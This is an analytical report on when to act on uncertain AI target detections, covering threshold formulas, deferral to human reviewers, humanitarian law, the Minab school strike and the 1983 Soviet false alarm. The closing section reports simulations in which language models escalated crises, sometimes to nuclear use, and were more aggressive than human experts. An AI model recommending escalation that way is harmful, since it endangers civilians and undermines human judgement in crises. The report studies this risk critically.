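An operator who knows how often a recogniser is right still has to decide whether to act on the next detection, check it or hold off. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease and the available tests are poor. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for making that choice in 1975, and it works equally well when a recogniser detects a possible vehicle under trees.

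### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher, W the loss from wrongly acting (striking something else) and H the loss from wrongly holding (leaving a launcher alone). A right decision causes no loss.

- Acting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W.
- Holding is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × H.

Acting has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × H, which rearranges to p > W/(W + H). If a commander thinks a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, then W = 19, H = 1 and the threshold is 95%. If p is 90%, striking ten such vehicles would on average mean one wrong strike, for a total harm of 19, while holding off from all ten would on average miss nine launchers, for a total harm of 9.

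Now suppose a drone can settle the question, but diverting it from other work carries a loss of 0.3, whatever the probability. Checking is then better than holding when p is above 30%, and better than acting until p reaches about 98.4%, where 19 × (1 − p) falls to 0.3.

| Probability of a launcher | Cost of acting | Cost of holding | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | Hold |
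| 65% | 6.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 | Check |
| 96% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.3 | Check |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.3 | Act |

With a check available, the 95% threshold hardly matters, because checking is the best choice on both sides of it.

Real checks make mistakes, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas for that case. If the second sensor confirms 90% of launchers but also 5% of other vehicles, and the penalty for checking is still 0.3, checking is best only when the probability that the vehicle is a launcher is between about 68% and 97.8%. At 40%, for example, a positive result would raise the probability to only 92%, so the commander would hold whatever the result.

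Choosing W and H is the hard part. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, although calculations based on the harms involved put the threshold at 2–3%. One likely reason is that doctors gave more weight to harm they caused than to harm they failed to prevent. The threshold also depended heavily on urgency. In a study using written cases, doctors' choices implied a threshold of 3.4% for unstable hospital patients with possible tuberculosis and about 80% for stable ones. Commanders may likewise state one rule and follow another. A staff can check for this by agreeing on W and H before an operation and comparing them with past decisions.

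### When the probability is itself in doubt

Suppose a recogniser's launcher detections are right 99% of the time when the enemy has no decoys in the area and 60% of the time when it does. If an analyst puts the chance of decoys at 10%, the average accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, just over the threshold. For a single decision with no check available, only this average matters, and acting is the better choice under the rule.

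But most of the errors would occur together, when decoys were present. A unit that acted on 100 such detections would then be wrong about 40 times, compared with about once if there were no decoys. Finding out first whether there are decoys, and holding if there are, would cut the expected loss per decision from 0.93 to 0.23.

Inflated scores do the most damage at the top of the scale, because people skip the check when a score is very high. If detections scored at 0.99 are right only 80% of the time, acting on one has an expected loss of 3.8, compared with 0.3 for checking it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 98.4%, testers would need about 190 detections with that score, all correct, in conditions like the present ones. Few units will have such a record, so most should check even their highest-scoring detections whenever they have time.

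### Software that passes on hard cases

Software can do some of this sorting. In selective prediction, a model gives no answer when its confidence is below a cut-off, and a person may take the case instead. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces the theory to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a recogniser is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. If it withholds its 200 least confident answers, and 100 of those would have been wrong, it is right in 750 of the remaining 800, or about 94%.

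Learning to defer also takes the person's ability into account. Developers train the system on cases that both people and software have answered, so that it learns which of them is more likely to be right. In early tests of Maven, the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%. Passing snowy images to analysts would probably have helped, but passing on hazy ones might only have caused delay if the analysts could not see through the haze either.

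Both methods need the system's weaknesses to show up in its scores or its training record. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with added simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the models' confidence scores stayed so high that they still answered nearly every case. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not solve the problem. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The models built for satellite images became more overconfident than those built for ordinary photographs. These were civilian tasks such as classifying land, but a military recognition system that relies on its own confidence scores could fail in the same way.

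*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar problem on artificial data and on cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system, and recommends adding software that detects such shifts. Learned deferral has other problems. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), its behaviour depended on the penalty developers had set for a referral, especially when images were degraded.

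*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible shift in the data unless it makes assumptions about the shift or sometimes declines to answer. One approach uses unlabelled examples from the new setting to keep errors there low. However, it limits refusals only on familiar data, so when conditions change, as with the first snow of winter, such a system might refer almost every case to people.

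Selective prediction misses unknown unknowns because nothing lowers the confidence score, and learned deferral misses them because the training record contains no earlier cases like them. A unit should therefore also have people review a random sample of high-confidence detections.

### What the law does not let a commander trade

The formula treats a wrong strike as a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, sets limits on this:

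- **Article 50** requires people to treat someone as a civilian if there is doubt.
- **Article 52** requires them to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object such as a school or house is not in military use.
- **Article 57** requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out not to be.

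If a commander thinks that missing a militant is four times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, the threshold falls to 20%, and the formula would allow an attack on someone who is 80% likely to be a civilian. Article 50 forbids that attack, however harmful the commander thinks a miss would be. But the rules on doubt do not cover uncertainty over whether a vehicle is a launcher or an army lorry, because both are military targets. That reasoning does not apply to a vehicle that might be a farmer's lorry.

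States and lawyers disagree about how much doubt bars an attack, but the British and International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) positions conflict less than they seem to because they apply at different stages. The 1987 ICRC commentary on Article 57 tells planners to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the rule does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. Slight doubt is therefore a reason to check, and substantial doubt after the check is a reason not to attack. The British wording does not excuse a commander who has a drone overhead from using it to check.

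The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. It argued that such a presumption could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. In 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position and added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. Commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, as quoted in a second Lieber Institute commentary on the revision. The quoted rule does not specify how strong that information must be. Voss (2023), in *Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considers the legal change significant but thinks it has created confusion about how to apply it.

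The ICRC insists in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that people must make the legal judgement and that relying on a single AI system's output is unlikely to be enough. It wants users to have time to think and to be able to cross-check outputs against another source. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July would go further by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

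### The argument over a fixed number

A published threshold would make decisions more consistent. Without one, a commander who attacks at 60% and another who waits for 95% may both believe they are following the rule on doubt. Investigators could also compare the threshold with results. If strikes approved at "95%" are right 70% of the time, either the estimates or the approvals are faulty.

One argument against a fixed legal threshold, such as 95%, is that it is useless when applied to a raw score that nobody has calibrated. Staff under pressure may also raise a 93 to a 95. Another argument is that the certainty required should depend on the circumstances. An attack that can wait until tomorrow should require more certainty than one on a launcher preparing to fire. The US government takes this position in the related debate on human control of autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber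 Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates opposed fixed formulas in 2025 and 2026 and said that "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately not a single standard.

Announcing a threshold also raises a political objection, because a force that sets it at 95% admits that up to 50 of every 1,000 strikes it approves may be wrong. This is uncomfortable, but withholding the number does not reduce the errors.

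A numerical threshold is best used as a minimum. No strike goes ahead below it, and above it a person still has to judge the evidence and the expected harm to civilians. Another option is to compare the software with people. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would, as Just Security notes, require proof that AI systems used for force have an error rate no higher than that of trained operators, a standard the early version of Maven would not have met.

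### Fifty hours of review a day

A referral is useful only if somebody has time to review it. If a system processes 1,000 cases a day and refers 20% of them, and each referral takes 15 minutes to review, the 200 referrals require 50 hours of work. If a reviewer can manage six hours of careful review in a shift, the unit needs nine reviewers. With three, it can either review 72 cases properly and leave 128 for the next day, when another 200 will arrive, or review all 200 in about five minutes each.

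The average also understates the work on the worst days. If snow doubles the share of cases referred, the work rises to 100 hours just as the software becomes least reliable. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, warn that automating complex tasks may do little to reduce the overall workload and create sudden peaks. The referred cases are also the hard ones, so they may take more than 15 minutes each.

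The threshold rule can reduce the reviewers' workload. If 80 of the 200 referred cases have a probability below 30%, the unit can hold on those without a review, which cuts the work to 30 hours. A commander who still lacks reviewers should hold the unreviewed cases or look for fewer targets. Shortening every review makes automation bias more likely, though it is tempting because it leaves the number of approvals unchanged.

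Just Security questions whether operators who validate hundreds of recommendations at speed can judge them independently. It reports that the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 250 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many people, so the number of targets alone doesn't prove that the reviews were superficial. But a team of 20 on the same shifts would have had less than ten minutes per target, even if it did nothing else.

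### When waiting costs lives

The delay from a review can also cause harm. Suppose the launcher may be about to fire at a town. The commander now sets H at 40 and keeps W at 19, so the threshold for acting without a check falls from 95% to 32%. Suppose also that a real launcher has a 25% chance of firing before the check is finished. The expected loss from checking is now 0.3 + 10p, because a quarter of 40 is 10. Checking is the best choice when p is between about 1% and 64%. Above 64%, acting at once is best under the rule, whereas in the earlier example that point was 98.4%.

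This is a serious argument against making every referral compulsory, but the calculation depends heavily on the claim that the launcher is about to fire, which may itself come from software. Staff should demand separate evidence that a launch is imminent, such as a raised launch tube or radio traffic. They can also lower H while they wait by warning the town or alerting air defences. Urgency also does not remove the legal presumption about people whose status is in doubt.

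For situations where no attack is imminent, the ICRC points to "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. The US Army has taught this practice to its troops.

### Approval without control

Oliverio reported that on 16 September 2026 witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

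In some of the Patriot accidents of 2003, a person confirmed the attack on a friendly aircraft, which supports the witnesses' point. A person who approves a target has control only if they have the time, information and authority to refuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress in June to require enough time and information for "genuine judgment".

The over-reliance rate in exercises with planted errors is a better measure of whether control is missing than the approval rate, which may be high because the system is usually right.

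Two Senate bills from June 2026 would put the conditions for control into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a named decision-maker with the "practical ability" to pause or override a high-risk system, and procedures for passing uncertain or anomalous outputs to further human review. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets. A system that could not stay within its assigned time, area and set of targets would have to break off until people had reassessed the situation. A Senate panel has approved rules on military AI, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through the full Congress as uncertain.

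Neither bill's requirements for review set a number of minutes or a maximum caseload. Units would have to decide these for themselves.

### A referral procedure

Referring a case upward is a kind of check, and its drawbacks include the delay. It is worthwhile only if the recipient has something the sender lacks, such as another sensor, expert knowledge or the authority to accept the risk. The time limits in this example would vary with the mission.

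| Trigger | Who reviews it, and how | Time limit | Who may waive the review | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected probability is in the range where checking is best | An analyst, using a source other than AI | 20 minutes | The commander who would approve the strike | Hold |
| The target, terrain or weather is outside the tested conditions | An analyst, who ignores the score and examines the original data | 30 minutes | A commander one level higher | Hold |
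| A record has no date or is too old for its type | An analyst, using a fresh look at the site | Before approval | A commander one level higher | Take the target off the list |
| There are signs of civilians or a protected site | The commander, with a legal adviser | None | Nobody | Hold |
| An attack on friendly forces seems to have begun | The duty officer, using other sensors | The time left before impact | The commander on the spot | Take shelter and use defences as existing orders allow |

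The random sample comes on top of these cases. If the software is confident about 800 detections a day, reviewing 2% of them takes four hours.

Anyone who waives a warning should have to record their name and a reason for each target separately, rather than clearing 50 warnings with a single button. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Allowing only a higher commander to waive the most serious warnings also takes that decision away from the person under the most pressure to finish the list.

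Each referral should include a specific question, a deadline and the default action if no one replies. "Is this site still military? Reply by 14:20 or we hold" is much easier to answer than "Please advise". The referral should go to a named officer with a named deputy, and silence should never count as approval.

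## The Minab school strike, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial American inquiry found US forces were probably responsible. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its full findings, so the public account relies heavily on anonymous officials. If they are right, the US military already had the information that would have prevented the strike.

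### A school with a military record

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reports that a wall has separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the watchtowers were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and the school had been online for years.

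America's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets and assigns an office to update each entry. The office responsible for this site's entry was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The entry still described a military site. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which was more concerned with missiles, China and North Korea.

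In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. A US official told the Associated Press (AP) that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

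The New York Times found that the military had used seven-year-old images. Their age cannot be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the play area. Noticing the school required looking for signs of one or comparing the images with older ones, and a reviewer who believed the entry had little reason to do either.

### From the target list to the strike

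The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Nobody has established publicly whether the school was among the older targets or the new ones. The Post's sources did not agree on what planners thought the building was. One said the target list described it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

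The software that staff used to develop targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. In Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that this finding never reached the database either.

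The Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg reported in September that the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) both draw on the full text of Bloomberg's investigation, and neither describes Maven as ordering or carrying out the attack.

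Legal advisers normally review a target before a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. It is unclear who approved this one, or whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role. A former official told the AP that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the Pentagon's lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals.

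Accounts of the strike differ. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., but a father who survived said he arrived at the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. The AP found that staff called parents to collect their children before the strike, after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents after the first of three missiles, and the second then hit that room. The order matters because a pause between missiles might have given someone time to stop the later ones, but the father remembered a gap of only five or ten seconds.

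### How many people died

Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so researchers had to work from a distance. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council also counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes.

Iranian figures are higher and vary. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Türk (2026) cited the figure of 168 in March, in *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*. Later reports attribute a toll of 168 children and 14 adults to state media, while Stewart and Ali cite Iranian officials who put the toll at more than 175. Airwars's count is the best supported because others can check its list of names.

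### Three accounts of the cause

The earliest detailed account was *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas people had selected this site in advance. A former defence official quoted by the Post also cautioned against assuming that Maven was involved. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and might have caught it.

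CNN's July account also blamed people, but different ones. It said analysts had not updated the data, but the software did flag the data as old, and senior commanders chose to go ahead. CNN's sources said this decision contributed directly to the strike.

According to Bloomberg's September account, people involved in the internal review said that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's AI recommendations, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. They described the overconfidence as one failure in a chain that also included the outdated intelligence and the wrong classification.

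These accounts are mostly compatible. A wrong entry could have reached Maven, staff could have trusted the resulting recommendation, and commanders under pressure could have skipped the check that would have exposed the error. The accounts conflict mainly over how far AI selected fixed targets. The March sources played this down, but senior officials later said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets, as Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

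Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the review, while the March sources spoke before investigators had submitted their report. But all three accounts depend on unnamed people, some of whom may want another office to take the blame. Over-reliance is also hard to establish afterwards, because investigators would need to know what staff would have done with the same list if a person had compiled it.

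Some legal commentators think the argument over whether AI or people made the mistake is too narrow. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Writers at the legal site Lawfare blame the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it used AI. This is the most convincing reading of the evidence so far, because an old entry does harm only when somebody acts on it, and faster software lets staff act on many more entries before anyone checks them.

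### Which uncertainty, and could a score have reflected it?

The building was a school, and a recent photograph or an internet search could have confirmed this. The doubt came from the quality of the evidence, not from chance. For the commanders, the analyst's note was an unknown known. The alerts about old data also created a known unknown, because the commanders could tell that some entries were probably wrong but not which ones.

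A confidence score based on the database entry could not have reflected any of this. If Maven treated the entry as correct, the site would have looked like a strong target because it was a fixed building with exact coordinates on a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security warns that such software may give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". It is not publicly known what score, if any, Maven displayed for the school.

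A score based on the age of the entry would have been more useful. If 1% of sites changed their use each month, as in the earlier invented example, an entry that was correct ten years ago would have only about a 30% chance of still being correct (0.99^120). Software that compared old and new images could also have picked out this particular building. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request such a comparison if they notice something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

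### Who could have stopped it

The analyst's tool and the public internet both showed that the building was a school. The software used to develop targets included a general warning that many records were old. The people with the authority to cancel the strike reportedly saw only that warning.

| Person or office | What they reportedly had | What could have stopped the strike | What remains unclear |
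|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Signs that the building's use had changed | A correction to the target database | Whether there was a procedure for requesting one |
| Office responsible for the entry | A classification from before the wall | A fresh check of the site, or a search of other tools | Which office it was |
| Target developers | The old classification and old images | A recent image, a map search or the school's website | Whether they had time to look |
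| Staff using Maven | A recommendation with coordinates and a priority | A check of the entry behind the recommendation | What the screen showed about its age |
| Legal adviser | A target file based on the old classification | Asking when somebody had last checked the site | Whether the adviser asked |
| Senior commanders | Alerts about outdated intelligence | Leaving the site off the list until someone had checked it | Whether they waived the alert for this site or for many at once |

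Time was short, but this was not an emergency like a launcher about to fire. The United States chose when to start the war, and the target was a building that could not be moved. Commanders had reasons to hit many sites at once, including surprise. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, also testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base. But they could have attacked the rest of the base without aiming at this building. If a rule had removed targets from the list when nobody had rechecked their old records, the school would have survived the first wave.

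The workload was probably manageable too. If half of the first day's 1,000 targets had outdated records, 16 people could have rechecked them all in one eight-hour shift, at 15 minutes per target. The number of outdated records is unknown, and some checks would have taken much longer, but planners had weeks to do them.

The Minab strike also shows a weakness in the rule that only a higher commander may waive serious warnings. According to CNN's sources, the people who bypassed these warnings were already senior, so sending the decision further up might have changed nothing. Requiring a separate reason for each waiver would probably have helped more.

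### An unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant images and intelligence in the third stage, but according to Cohen's sources, nobody had asked them to by early July. A US official replied that an independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the inquiry's report in April, and Central Command kept it for further examination because, the official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers.

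Cohen's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, even though the interviews could help commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. If so, the lessons of Minab risked becoming another unknown known.

President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. Cooper went a little further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The evidence for American responsibility is strong, because experts identified Tomahawk missiles from video and fragments, and neither Iran nor Israel has them.

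In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a repeat. Senator Tim Kaine sent seven questions later that month. The two most useful for anyone running a similar system are what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. Kaine (2026) also asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after the 2019 warning. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the AP that he too expected a full report.

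On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon to give a release date by the 26th. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians.

### What the UN-backed experts found

The UN-backed mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It drew on 73 interviews for its whole report on Iran, as well as satellite images, photographs and video, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The United States did not answer its requests for information. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes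 Analysis* (2026) quotes a paragraph in which the mission acknowledged that it had neither those answers nor the full results of the American inquiry.

The mission also concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile. This finding is consistent with the account of the old database entry, in which planners aimed at the building because they thought it was military, so it does not establish that they knew it was a school.

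Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission's investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, but the Opinio Juris commentary calls the mission's reasoning unconvincing. Before the July revelations, Just Security argued that a mistake based on old data would probably fall short of a war crime, but that failing to verify the target could still break the law on precautions. CNN's report strengthens the case that commanders had reason to check, although a warning that a record is old is not the same as a warning that the building is a school.

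### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command has since tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike.

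Using AI to check records is a sensible response because software can compare thousands of sites with maps and recent images faster than people can. A system that looked up each target on a public map might well have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so unless a person does, the same error may return in the next plan.

The new flags will also be wrong much of the time. If 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and the software catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the rest, about 50 of its 59 flags will be false. Two people could check all 59 in a day at 15 minutes each. The military has published no figures on how often the new checks are right or how often people override them.

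*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that AI systems had largely worked as programmed in Iran, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If that is correct, better flags will help only if commanders also slow down enough to act on them.

### Would a clearer warning have helped?

If CNN's sources are right, the system did communicate uncertainty, and commanders went ahead anyway. More specific wording might still have made a difference. The warning "This record is out of date" applied to many targets, so it gave commanders no particular reason to doubt this one. A warning that said "An analyst reported changes here in 2019, and the building may now be a school" would have been much harder to dismiss. To produce it, the system needed a link between two databases, not a better measure of confidence.

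The Minab case cannot settle whether words communicate uncertainty better than numbers, or whether a calibrated score would have made staff more careful, because the public does not know what they saw on the screen. It also does not establish how much AI added to the danger, since mistaken strikes happened long before Maven existed. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

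Minab is also a single failure, chosen because it was so terrible. Judging the decision to bypass the warnings would require knowing how many other targets carried the same alert and how many of those turned out to be wrong, both of which the Pentagon could probably count.

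## Uncertain warnings and crisis escalation

At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed a warning that their records were old. In a crisis between two states, believing a warning too readily may be more dangerous than ignoring one, because the response can start or widen a war.

### How lost uncertainty makes a conflict worse

A false warning does most harm when people treat it as certain. Early on 9 November 1979, missile crews stationed under the American Great Plains received a false warning of a massive Soviet nuclear strike. They strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

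A tentative forecast can also come to sound more certain as people pass it on. Suppose an analyst writes that there is a realistic possibility (40% to 50%) that a neighbouring state will attack. A staff officer shortens this to "the neighbour may attack", and a minister tells an ally that the neighbour is planning to attack. Although the evidence has not changed, the ally puts its forces on alert, and the neighbour sees this.

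Speed leaves less time to catch such errors. If AI lets one side find and strike targets within minutes, the other side has to decide sooner whether an alarm is real, and it may move its forces before anyone has checked.

Governments also don't know how much their rivals rely on AI. If one government disperses its bombers as a precaution after a software alert, its rival sees only the bombers moving. Governments may even have a reason to exaggerate their reliance on AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Such exaggeration makes it harder for a rival to tell an accident from a decision.

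### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that an American nuclear missile was on its way, and then four more. Relations were already very tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and killed all 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Petrov judged it to be a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors at the time.

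Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 Soviet missile warning to be false. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a barrage, not the five missiles the satellites reported. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators eventually traced the alarm to sunlight on high clouds.

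Petrov's doubt was useful because he had evidence to check the warning against, not just a dislike of the machine. He compared the warning with what he knew about how an attack would look. He also had radar, a second sensor that sunlight on clouds could not trigger, which could help only because he waited for its readings.

Petrov's reasoning could still have been wrong, since an enemy might have opened with a few missiles aimed at command centres. Nobody can know whether his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear attack, as the US National Park Service and many others say it did, because Soviet leaders might also have waited for radar confirmation. According to armscontrol.ru, Petrov believed investigators then tried to make him a scapegoat for a flawed system that had been rushed into service. An officer who expects such treatment has a strong reason to pass on the next alarm without comment.

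### What the base rate adds

The base-rate method used earlier for missile launchers also works for nuclear alarms, where real cases are far rarer. In an invented example, a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The warning would show only a few missiles in 2% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms, and radar would detect nothing in 5% of real attacks and 99% of false alarms.

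| | Calm period | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack on a given night | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |
| The same, once it shows only five missiles | about 1 in 2,500 | about 29% |
| The same, once the radar also stays silent | about 1 in 50,000 | about 2% |

A system that catches nearly every attack still produces about 100 false alarms for every real one in the calm period, but in the crisis the same alarm looks almost certain to be real. This is dangerous because nobody knows the true base rate of attacks, and frightened leaders will assume a high one. By 1983, for example, the Soviet leadership believed that the United States was preparing a surprise attack.

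The last row is the most useful for designers of warning systems. Two officers whose initial estimates of the chance of an attack differ by a factor of a thousand would both conclude, after seeing the missile count and the radar, that the alarm is probably false. As with launchers, this holds only if the sensors fail for different reasons and there is time to consult both.

### Early experiments with language models

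Since 2024, researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world over 14 days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the team ran each one ten times. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most severely.

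Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Payne's summary says the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the people. It drops "can be" and applies "significantly" to the aggression instead of the effect of changes in the scenario. Payne is a careful specialist, and a tired staff officer could overstate a finding at least as easily when passing it on.

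### 64,000 answers about going to war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested what makes a model favour military intervention. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and the defence of a partner country, and varied seven facts in each. Each fact had two settings, such as a high or low chance of victory, which gives 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. GPT-4o-mini responded to each combination 100 times with a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

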